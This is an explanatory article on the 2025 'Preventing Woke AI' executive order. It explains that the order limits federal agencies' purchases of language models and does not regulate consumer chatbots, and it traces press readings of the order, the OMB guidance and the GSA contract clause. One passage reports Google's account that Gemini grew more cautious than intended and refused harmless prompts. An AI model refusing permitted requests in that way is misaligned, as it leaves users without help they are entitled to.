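# The "Preventing Woke AI" order and the claim that it regulates consumer chatbots

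## What the order says and whom it binds (July 2025)

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is a directive on government purchasing that US President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) only if it meets two conditions, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". "Woke" is a mostly hostile label for progressive views on race, gender and social justice. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI output. Agencies are still putting the order into practice. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Defense Department sent its buyers contract templates for applying the order in October 2026.

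The order applies to federal purchasing and puts no duty on any company for what it sells to the public. A developer that never seeks federal business may give its chatbot whatever political slant it likes, and no official can use this order to stop it. People sometimes describe the order as a ban on "woke AI" in general, or as a rule for public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a short explainer from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, misstates the order's legal effect when it opens by saying that the order "prohibits AI models that incorporate or promote" DEI and related concepts. It mentions federal purchasing only in the next sentence.

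### Orders, purchases and models

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It is not a statute, which only Congress can pass. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), which discusses a later AI order, explains that a president can use an executive order to announce policy goals and to direct executive branch officials and agencies.

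Some orders do reach private companies, but only when the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue them, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that authority. When Trump issued an order in April 2020 meant to keep meat and poultry processors open during the pandemic, he could rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritise contracts and allocate materials for national defense.

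Procurement, the buying of goods and services by government agencies, works differently because the government acts as a customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes the usual sequence. An agency decides what it needs and posts a solicitation, which describes the purchase and how the agency will judge offers. Companies submit offers, the agency awards a contract, and its staff check that the government gets what it paid for. A company enters this process by choice, and the terms bind it because it agreed to them. The difference also matters for free speech because, according to the regulatory news service MLex, the First Amendment stops the government from outlawing types of speech but lets it send a message through its spending.

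The order defines a large language model (LLM) as a generative AI model whose training on vast and diverse datasets enables it to answer prompts in natural language. A chatbot is a product built around such a model. Its behavior depends partly on the model's training and partly on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before the user's message. A system prompt might tell the model to cite its sources or to present several positions on a disputed question. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the federal guidance on the order, lists system prompts among the things an agency may ask a vendor about. Two products built on the same model can behave differently because their system prompts differ, and changing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model.

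### The day of the signing and the episode behind the order

Trump signed the order on the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations. He signed two other AI orders that day, according to *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* (Crouse, 2025). One set up a program to promote exports of American AI technology, and the other opened federal land to data centers and sped up their permits. Neither concerns the content of a model's answers.

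The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, covers topics including deregulation, worker training, scientific research, cybersecurity and diplomacy. It also recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This recommendation became the order, but with a change in wording. The plan's condition applies to developers and "their systems", which could cover everything a company makes, while the order's condition applies to the LLM that an agency buys.

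Section 1 of the order gives three examples of biased output without naming a company. In the first, a "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. In the third, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

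Gizmodo read the historical images as an apparent reference to Google's Gemini. In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to the Gemini chatbot app. Michigan Public (2025) recalled that the generator's output included Black and Asian men as US founding fathers and ethnically diverse Vikings. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google had wanted neither inaccurate history nor refusals to depict any group.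 Trump's order states the cause of the historical images more bluntly, saying that the developer trained the model "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

According to The Week's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), venture capitalists including David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had discussed the ideas behind the order for more than a year and were angry mainly about Google's image tool.

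The other two examples probably date from the same few weeks, though their identification is less certain. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reported that Gemini declined to show white people but readily produced images celebrating the achievements of Native Americans and Asians. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) recorded Gemini's reply about the nuclear apocalypse. But the Daily Dot reported that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promotes as anti-woke, had given one user a nearly identical answer.

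Whichever models Trump's drafters had in mind, the examples in section 1 match the behavior of chatbots that private individuals were using in early 2024, and none involves a government system. The best-known example is Gemini's pictures, which came from a separate image model, Imagen 2, whereas the order's binding parts cover models that generate language. A reader who stops after section 1 could easily conclude that the order governs consumer products.

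### The text, section by section

The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), has five sections. Section 1, which sets out the purpose, contains the sentence that bears most directly on public chatbots. Trump wrote that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models ..." but "has the obligation not to procure" models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. "Hesitant" is a soft word, and it would not prevent a president from regulating later under some other authority. But the sentence does distinguish the private market, which Trump left alone in this order, from the government's own purchases.

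Section 2 defines "agency" as an executive department, a military department, an independent establishment of the executive branch or a wholly owned government corporation. The definition excludes Congress, the courts, the states and private companies. The section also defines "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". It does not define "developer" or "vendor", although both words appear later in the order.

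Section 3 requires agency heads to "procure only those LLMs" developed in accordance with the two Unbiased AI Principles, which it then lists.

Under the truth-seeking principle, an LLM must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is ...". The principle applies regardless of the developer's intentions, so a model that accidentally invents a court case fails to meet it, just as a deliberately slanted model does. Since all LLMs make some factual errors, a strict reading would prevent agencies from buying any of them. Section 4 softens the requirement by directing that the guidance account for technical limitations.

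The principle of ideological neutrality has two sentences. The first requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The words "such as" make DEI an example, so on its face the rule covers dogmas of the right as well as the left. Under the second, developers "shall not intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in what a model writes unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

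That exception is wide. If an official asks for a one-sided speech in favor of a bill, the model may write one, because the user prompted the judgment. A developer may also build in a judgment that nobody asked for if users can readily find out about it. Section 4 supports this reading by describing neutrality as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and letting vendors satisfy it by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A model with an openly declared slant might therefore comply with the sentence about developers but violate the one about neutral, nonpartisan tools. Trump did not specify in the order which sentence prevails.

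Section 4 gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, 120 days to issue guidance on carrying out the policy. The office issued it on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The guidance had to allow vendors to take different approaches and, where practicable, avoid requiring them to disclose model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. It also had to include exceptions for national security systems and factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to agencies' own LLMs and to other kinds of AI.

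The same section requires agency heads to include in each new LLM contract a term "that the procured LLM comply" with the principles, and to revise existing contracts where practicable. Companies take on this obligation by signing a contract. If a vendor breaks the term and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the system.

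Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government or "any other person", so a user who gets a slanted answer from a public chatbot cannot sue its maker under the order. Presidents routinely include this clause in their orders, and it does not by itself show that the order imposes no duties on anyone. The grammar of section 3 is stronger evidence of whom the order binds.

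### Where the misreading can start

The sentence that begins "Developers shall not intentionally encode" describes what an agency may buy, but it sounds like a general prohibition when quoted alone. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) mentions procurement in the first sentence of its summary, but then presents the rule for developers as a separate requirement, stating that the order "Requires developers to not intentionally encode" certain judgments. The key facts on the same page list the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. Similarly, if a school board told its schools to buy only lunches that meet a standard, and the standard read "Cooks shall not use peanuts", the board would not have banned peanuts from the town's restaurants.

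The purpose section adds to the confusion because it discusses the part AI will play in how "Americans of all ages" learn and find information, which sounds broader than office software. It also lists the objectionable concepts, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation presented as prohibited. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet issued on the day of the signing, likewise describes Trump as "protecting Americans from biased AI outputs", just after a sentence that limits the order to models "procured by the Federal government". A purpose section gives reasons and can help in interpreting a command, but it does not extend the command to more people.

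A third phrase deserves more weight because it is part of the command itself. Agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that the requirement concerns how a company made the model as well as the copy it delivers. Companies commonly build their government and public products on the same underlying model. If a developer had deliberately trained a political judgment into that model, a neutral system prompt for the government version might not fix the problem. On this reading, a vendor could have a commercial reason to change its public products too. However, Section 4 points to a narrower test, because the contract term concerns "the procured LLM" and disclosure can satisfy the neutrality requirement. The phrase allows for the possibility that the government's buying power will influence public chatbots, but it imposes no rule on them.

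### What a rule for the market would need

A rule for consumer chatbots would have to identify the companies it covers, such as everyone who offers an LLM to the US public or every developer above a certain size. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) does not even define "developer". The official compilation of presidential documents accurately indexes the order as "regulation of use in Federal Government".

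Such a rule would also need a legal basis. Trump issued the order under the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" and named no statute that empowers him to set standards for privately sold software. He hardly needed one to instruct his own agencies about their purchases. To impose the same principles on every chatbot company, he would have had to rely on an act of Congress or face the objection that defeated Truman. He would also have faced First Amendment objections. The later guidance likewise covers only purchasing, and Vought expressly excluded agencies' regulatory actions on uses of AI outside the government.

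Finally, the order has no penalty for companies without government business, such as a fine or a requirement to withdraw a product, which a rule for the whole market would need. Its only sanction is losing the contract and paying to remove the system. A vendor penalized this way can still sell the same model to the public.

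## How supporters, critics and the press described the order (July to December 2025)

In the months after the signing, some people wrongly wrote that the order bans certain AI models outright. Others wrote that it tests companies, when it actually tests the models that agencies buy. Many described the purchasing rule correctly but predicted that it would change public chatbots anyway. The order's text establishes whom it binds, but it can't confirm or rule out that prediction, which depends on how companies react.

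### What Trump and his aides said

In a speech on 23 July, Trump described the order both loosely and accurately within about two minutes. According to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he opened the subject with "once and for all, we are getting rid of woke". He complained that President Biden's subsidies for chip makers had forced companies to hire "woke people", which has nothing to do with chatbots, and said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". He then correctly described the order he was about to sign as banning the federal government from procuring AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas". He finished by encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". This appeal was addressed to the whole industry, but it was only an invitation, and nothing in the order corresponds to it.

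The aide who presented the order for signature said it would ensure neutrality when the government "procures or promotes different AI models". The order does cover procurement, but it sets no condition on which models the government may promote.

The White House fact sheet mixes broad and narrow wording in the same way. It includes the line about "protecting Americans from biased AI outputs" and the claim that the government "prevents the spread of biased or misleading outputs" by requiring neutral models. Read alone, that claim sounds like a policy for AI in general. But the passage begins with the integrity of "information and services provided to the American people", so "Americans" may mean people who deal with federal agencies. The order could benefit someone who uses an agency's chatbot, but it doesn't cover someone who uses ChatGPT at home.

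David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more careful. He told reporters on a call that the General Services Administration would write contract language on accuracy for the LLMs that the government buys, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Sacks later wrote on X that "now it's law: the federal government will not be buying WokeAI", as the Associated Press reported in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025). Calling the order "law" is loose, but the rest of his post is accurate.

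Several conservative outlets also got the scope right. Legal Insurrection's headline, *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), identifies both the restricted party and the restricted act. The Post Millennial's *Trump signs executive order banning government from using woke AI systems* is nearly as exact, but "using" is slightly broader than buying, because an agency can use a model it built itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* is less precise, describing the day's orders as getting "rid of woke" in AI and diversity programs "for the industry". The next day, the outlet wrote in *WATCH LIVE* (2025) that Trump had ended the possibility of grants to "woke" AI, though the order concerns purchases.

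### Claims that the order bans certain models

The clearest misreading is still the opening of the explainer from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit associated with the Black members of Congress. It first presents the order as a prohibition on AI models, then continues, "The order also prohibits federal agencies from procuring" biased models. The word "also" implies that the purchasing rule is in addition to a general prohibition, but the order contains no general prohibition.

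The foundation was more accurate in the explainer's later pages, where it wrote about "federally procured AI tools", noted that users can still ask for the disfavored concepts, and correctly described the contract terms and the charge for removing a system. It probably drafted the first page carelessly, since the rest of its account makes little sense if the order bans models everywhere. It also made a smaller mistake about disclosure, writing that vendors "must disclose" system prompts, evaluations or similar documents. The order only requires the guidance to let vendors demonstrate their neutrality by disclosing such documents.

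Newser's *Trump: We're Banning 'Wokeness' From AI Models* (2025) is even less accurate. Its headline attributes to Trump a sentence that does not appear in the transcript of his speech. The article calls the order "a ban on 'wokeness' in AI chatbots" and never mentions federal contracts or purchases, so even someone who reads past the headline doesn't learn that the order is limited to them. Newser summarizes other outlets' reporting, and one of its sources, Axios, had mentioned federal money in the headline of its own report on the signing.

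The news channel NTD gave three different accounts of the order in one article, *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). It first reported that the order introduces regulations that "prohibit the use of AI models" trained with DEI. A few lines later, it said the order tells agencies not to contract with any company that trains its AI on such ideas. Near the end, it said the order tells agency heads to procure only neutral and truth-seeking models, which is the only one of the three accounts that matches the order's text.

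Readers can also get the wrong idea when a writer omits the order's limit to federal purchasing. In a DC Journal opinion piece from the autumn of 2025, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the order "a sweeping mandate to eradicate imagined wokeism". Branch warned of "government control over truth and information" and compared the order with Chinese censorship. He never mentioned federal purchasing, though he also did not write that the order binds the makers of public chatbots.

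No fact-checking organization appears to have examined the claim that the order bans or regulates public chatbots. No one seems to have counted the social media posts that make this claim, so it is unknown how common the misreading is.

### From the model to the company

A subtler error concerns what the government must judge when it awards contracts. In Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), NPR's Bobby Allyn wrote that the order bans agencies from contracting with tech companies that "operate AI chatbots displaying partisan bias". The order instead sets conditions for the model an agency buys. An agency could therefore buy a model that meets both principles from a company that also runs a separately developed public chatbot with an open progressive slant, a contract that Allyn's wording would rule out.

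If the order tested companies rather than the products they sell to the government, every federal vendor would have a direct reason to change its public products, and the order would come much closer to regulating the market. The phrase "developed in accordance with" leaves some doubt about how the order applies when two products share a model, but the order does not require agencies to review everything a vendor sells.

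Writers on both sides made this shift. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, describes the order as requiring every AI developer that sells to agencies to be free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped Sacks define "woke AI" for the order, wrote in City Journal that Washington "will not do business with companies whose models" distort facts about race or sex. Rufo still got the main point right in the same article, explaining that AI companies can choose any ideology but the government will buy only neutral software.

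The broader wording of the AI Action Plan may have contributed to the confusion. Brookings quoted the plan's phrase about "top-down ideological bias" when describing what agencies must do. So did Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in letters to the heads of AI companies on the day of the signing.

### Predictions about public chatbots

Many critics understood that the order covers only government purchases but objected because they expected it to reach further in practice. Robertson's article in The Verge, *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, made the most detailed case. The headline is wrong because the order does not command tech companies to do anything. However, the line below it places the ban "in government", and Robertson quoted Trump's sentence about being hesitant to regulate the private marketplace.

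Robertson pointed out that nearly every large American maker of consumer LLMs has government contracts or wants them. These companies do not develop their government, business and consumer models entirely separately. A company could make a special government version, perhaps just by adding hidden instructions on certain topics. But reliably steering a model on something as broad as Trump's idea of DEI can be slow and expensive, so Robertson expected companies to change all their models. She also doubted that officials would respect the distinction between government and consumer versions. She asked whether the defense secretary would care that the Pentagon was buying a separate product, Claude Gov, if a post on X showed Anthropic's public chatbot Claude giving an answer that offended the administration.

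The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes how a company might make such changes. The company could block certain topics with filters, instruct the model to give particular answers, tell it to treat chosen sources as authoritative, or train it on slanted material. The center, a law and policy institute, expected changes to a model to carry over to the public applications built on it. A student using ChatGPT for an assignment on climate change would then get answers similar to an Environmental Protection Agency employee's. This assumes that the company alters the shared model, since a filter or system prompt on the government product alone would not affect the student. The center also conceded that it was too early to know, and that companies might only change how they talk about their models.

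The Associated Press quoted Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who directs a civil rights and technology center at The Leadership Conference, as saying that the order would have "massive influence in the industry right now". Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under Biden, called it a "softer but still coercive route" than China's direct regulation of AI, with federal contracts as the leverage. He expected companies to censor themselves to keep the money coming. In the version of the story published by WCCB Charlotte, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants*, the news agency itself wrote that the order "mimics China's state-driven approach". The version in The Star lacks that wording and explains that Chinese regulators approve models before release and require them to filter out banned content, while Trump's order calls for no such filters.

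Others expected pressure on companies without claiming that the order binds them. Markey (2025) wrote to the companies that the order would create "significant financial incentives" to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in Techdirt's *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare* that officials could exploit the new rules to make publicly available models worse. Stewart Gloster (2025), a former White House cybersecurity official, predicted in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* that state and local governments would follow the federal example. She correctly described the order as a restriction on procurement, but put quotation marks around a phrase, "exhibits political or ideological bias", that is not in it. She also wrote of concepts "banned from the training loop",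 although the order does not prohibit any training data.

Not everyone expected public and government chatbots to change together. A former senior AI official at a federal agency suggested that companies might produce one class of models for agencies and another for everyone else, according to Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025). Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told NPR that companies might launch "anti-woke" versions of their chatbots to win federal business. These predictions differ from Robertson's mainly on whether a separate government version is cheap enough to maintain and whether officials would accept it.

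Rufo also expected the order to have wider effects, but he welcomed the kind of influence that Robertson feared. He wrote that the theory behind the order is that Washington has "enormous influence over technology companies via contracting", and he predicted that the government's terms would profoundly influence the future of AI. Later in the article, he credited Trump with having shifted the direction of AI "away from woke", although agencies had not yet begun to carry out the order.

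### Those who found the order narrow

Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, had worried that the order would be heavy-handed. After reading it, he told the Washington Post that those fears were "overblown" (Oremus, 2025, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*). He told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch, frankly", because developers may build in an ideological agenda as long as they disclose it. This fairly describes the sentence about developers and the disclosure option. But Chilson went too far when he said that nothing in the order tells companies what output they can or cannot produce, because for models sold to agencies, it requires truthful answers and forbids responses slanted toward ideological dogmas.

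Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the "woke AI" label but found the text "pretty reasonable". Arnold thought the outcome would depend on enforcement, which would be fine if it focused on disclosure but would set a bad precedent if it involved ideological pressure. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also found the order's principles reasonable, if imperfectly expressed, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). Rozenshtein judged the order likely constitutional and called it a "strange blend of MAGA rhetoric and technocratic policy".

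The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the order does not directly regulate the production or use of LLMs and was unlikely to alter the market. But it objected that letting the government define ideological bias, even for contracts, "could set a dangerous precedent", because later administrations could change the definition. It quoted Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, as saying that things "always get hairy" when the government decides what such principles mean in practice. R Street was more worried about state laws such as Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which would bind private developers directly.

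Stefan Padfield, a conservative critic of corporate diversity policies, praised the order but regretted that Trump had not addressed disparate impact in it. Under that legal doctrine, a rule can count as discriminatory because of its unequal results. His comments appeared in early December in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Stefan Padfield* (2025).

### Why both sides made the order sound larger

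Supporters had a political reason to describe the order as broad. A new term in software contracts was unlikely to draw the applause that Michigan Public recorded for Trump's line about getting rid of woke. The failures that had angered his allies also came from chatbots that anyone could use, so a promise limited to office software would have seemed inadequate. Rufo had helped draft the order, so a broad effect on the industry also meant a larger achievement for him.

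Critics also had reasons to stress the widest possible effect. Accusing the government of censoring a chatbot that millions of people use is more serious than complaining about a fussy standard for government software, and more people have reason to care about it. Markey was asking companies to fight the order, so he had to persuade them that their own speech was at stake. It is also easier to object on free-speech grounds to control of private products than to the government's choice of what to buy. These reasons don't mean that the critics were insincere, and several of them stated the order's limits accurately.

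Trump's rhetoric then gave his opponents evidence. Newser and Brookings both quoted his line about getting rid of woke, but neither quoted his accurate description of the order from the same speech. On the supporters' side, Legal Insurrection predicted that critics would accuse Trump of trying to censor AI.

The companies did little to correct either side. Microsoft declined to comment to the Associated Press, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Palantir did not immediately respond. OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work to make ChatGPT objective already met the order's requirements.

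## What federal buyers must now require (December 2025 to late 2026)

The detailed guidance OpenAI was waiting for came on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In Memorandum M-26-04 (the OMB memo), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies which documents to request from companies that sell them LLMs and what to write into the contracts.

Vought's memo repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves "such as DEI" out of the neutrality principle. The omission changes nobody's legal duties, because a memo cannot amend an executive order. But an agency that copies the principle from the memo gets a rule against "ideological dogmas" without an example to suggest which ones its officials should look for.

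The memo covers any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it. Vought excluded agencies' regulatory actions on "non-agency uses of AI", such as a private person's use of ChatGPT. The memo therefore neither authorizes nor prevents a rule for consumer chatbots. Vought also excluded investigations that target an AI company and the development of AI tests for general use.

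### What a seller must hand over

An agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the LLM complies with the principles. Every solicitation has to request four items. One is the acceptable use policy, which contains the developer's rules on how customers may use the product. Another is a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests. The other two are user resources, such as tutorials or developer guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general email inbox.

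Large developers already publish much of this material for their ordinary customers. None of the four items has to include a measurement of political slant, so an agency that asks for nothing more will learn about a model's neutrality mainly from what the developer chose to put in the card.

Agencies may ask for more if they think the planned use calls for it. Vought suggested requesting the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation. An agency can also ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters block and request the results of bias evaluations. One common evaluation method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics. A tester might ask for the best case for a Republican tax plan, then for a Democratic one, and compare the length and tone of the answers and how readily the model gave each one.

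The optional list also includes any change a company made to comply with the rules of another government, including US states and foreign countries. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy a law in Colorado or the European Union might therefore have to tell the agency, although the memo does not forbid such an adjustment.

How much an agency should ask depends on the product and the seller. Vought expected truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. He also acknowledged that agencies often buy through resellers or software companies that did not develop the model and may have less information to give.

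The contract should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". A material term is one important enough that breaking it can justify ending the contract. Vought said this was meant to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. A single slanted answer would not by itself meet that description.

These requirements applied immediately to new solicitations. For existing contracts, agencies should add the terms where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a process for reporting bad outputs. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. The order has no end date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models after the memo's instructions lapsed.

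### Six cases

Whether the memo applies depends on who acquires a model and how, so it can cover one purchase of a model and not another. If a clerk at the Social Security Administration pays for a ChatGPT subscription at home, the requirements don't apply, because no agency bought it. They still wouldn't apply to that subscription if OpenAI sold the same model to the agency.

If the agency buys ChatGPT licences for the clerk's office, even through a reseller, it has to request the four items and include terms on the principles in the contract. A slanted answer could then become a contract matter between the agency and its vendor if the clerk received it on the office computer, but not if the clerk received it on their phone at home.

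The agency might next buy an LLM to answer visitors' questions about retirement benefits on its website. The requirements still apply because the agency procured the model, regardless of who types the questions. Vought noted that agencies may want extra documentation for public-facing models. This is the closest the principles come to covering a consumer chatbot, but the visitor is using a government service. If the agency had built the model itself, it would have to use factors listed in the memo to decide whether to apply the requirements.

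The requirements don't apply when a consulting firm that trains an agency's staff uses a chatbot to draft its own invoices. The memo excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, for administrative purposes and by its own choice. The requirements could apply if the contract required the firm to deliver an LLM or use one to do the work.

The agency's engineers could also download a model under a free open-source licence and run it on their own servers. In a footnote, Vought exempted models acquired this way but wrote that agencies should still check them against the principles before use. The exemption probably wouldn't help a company that charged the agency to host the same model, since the agency would then be buying a service.

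Finally, the requirements don't apply to LLMs in national security systems, because other policies govern those systems. This legal category includes systems for intelligence work and the command of military forces. Vought still encouraged agencies to follow the principles there as far as practicable.

### The GSA clause, from draft to final text

The memo left agencies to write the contract terms. The most widely used version is likely to come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. Its clause, 552.239-7001, mainly protects government data, for instance by stopping vendors from training their models on it. The provisions on bias are a small part of the text but drew a large share of the objections.

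GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026) and issued an informal one on 6 March, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was stricter than the order in some respects. It covered all AI systems, while the order is about LLMs. It restored the example that Vought had dropped, warning against "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also barred contractors from encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a system's output, and left out the order's exception for judgments that the user asked for or could readily find out about. Taken literally, this would have removed the option of building in a viewpoint and disclosing it. But contractors only had to make "commercial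 efforts" to follow the principles.

Under the draft, if an agency ended a contract because the vendor did not comply with the principles, the vendor would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit. The draft also gave the government a right to test systems with its own benchmarks and keep the benchmarks secret. But GSA limited the tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so even this strict version of the clause gave officials no right to test a vendor's public chatbot.

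Contractors objected quickly, and GSA (2026) accepted comments until 3 April. The Coalition for Government Procurement warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June that narrowed its coverage to LLMs. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed concessions to industry, including a cap on decommissioning costs, an exception for trade secrets, and a requirement to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Holland & Knight expected the finished rule to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts.

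The June draft kept the principles and drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, whose software platforms let agencies run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also wrote that contractors in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to ensure that the principles did not cover ordinary decisions about training data.

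Resellers' limited control over the model is a strong argument against requiring them to promise neutrality. A reseller can add a system prompt or a filter, but usually cannot retrain someone else's model or find out everything that went into it. The argument is weaker against a request for documents, because the OMB memo already lets agencies take into account what a seller can obtain.

GSA released the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had removed most mentions of the principles and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure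 the LLM to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis. This is much easier to meet than a duty to be truthful. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty, as under the order's truth-seeking principle.

Traces of the neutrality principle remain. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft would have ended a suspension once the vendor had dealt with the problem. Contractors must report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases biased output. On request, they must still provide documentation and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

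The final text caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, meaning the individual purchase and not the whole contract. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause and spends $700,000 removing the system, the vendor pays $500,000 and the agency pays the other $200,000. Under the March draft, the vendor would have owed the full $700,000 if the costs were reasonable.

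The clause applies only when the government is buying LLM functions, including those in document and productivity software. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause has no effect if the company uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. The clause therefore treats the consulting firm with the invoices much as the OMB memo does. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial products and services, but it is unclear whether the agency met that date.

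### How people received the final clause

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". She also pointed out that GSA was limited in what it could change, because the order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles.

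The OMB memo requires each LLM contract to address compliance with both principles, but the final GSA clause contains a promise about accuracy and no matching promise about neutrality. An agency that relied on the clause alone might have trouble showing that it had fully complied with the memo. It could add its own terms on neutrality.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, expected the "really scaled-back version" to do much less harm than the drafts. But he thought an administration with a political agenda could still read the accuracy requirement broadly and try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. If an official asks for the history of a federal housing program, for example, and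 the model includes a paragraph on racial segregation, reviewers might disagree about whether that paragraph is unsolicited ideology or part of the history. The government can choose its own tests, so the vendor may not know in advance which interpretation it has to satisfy.

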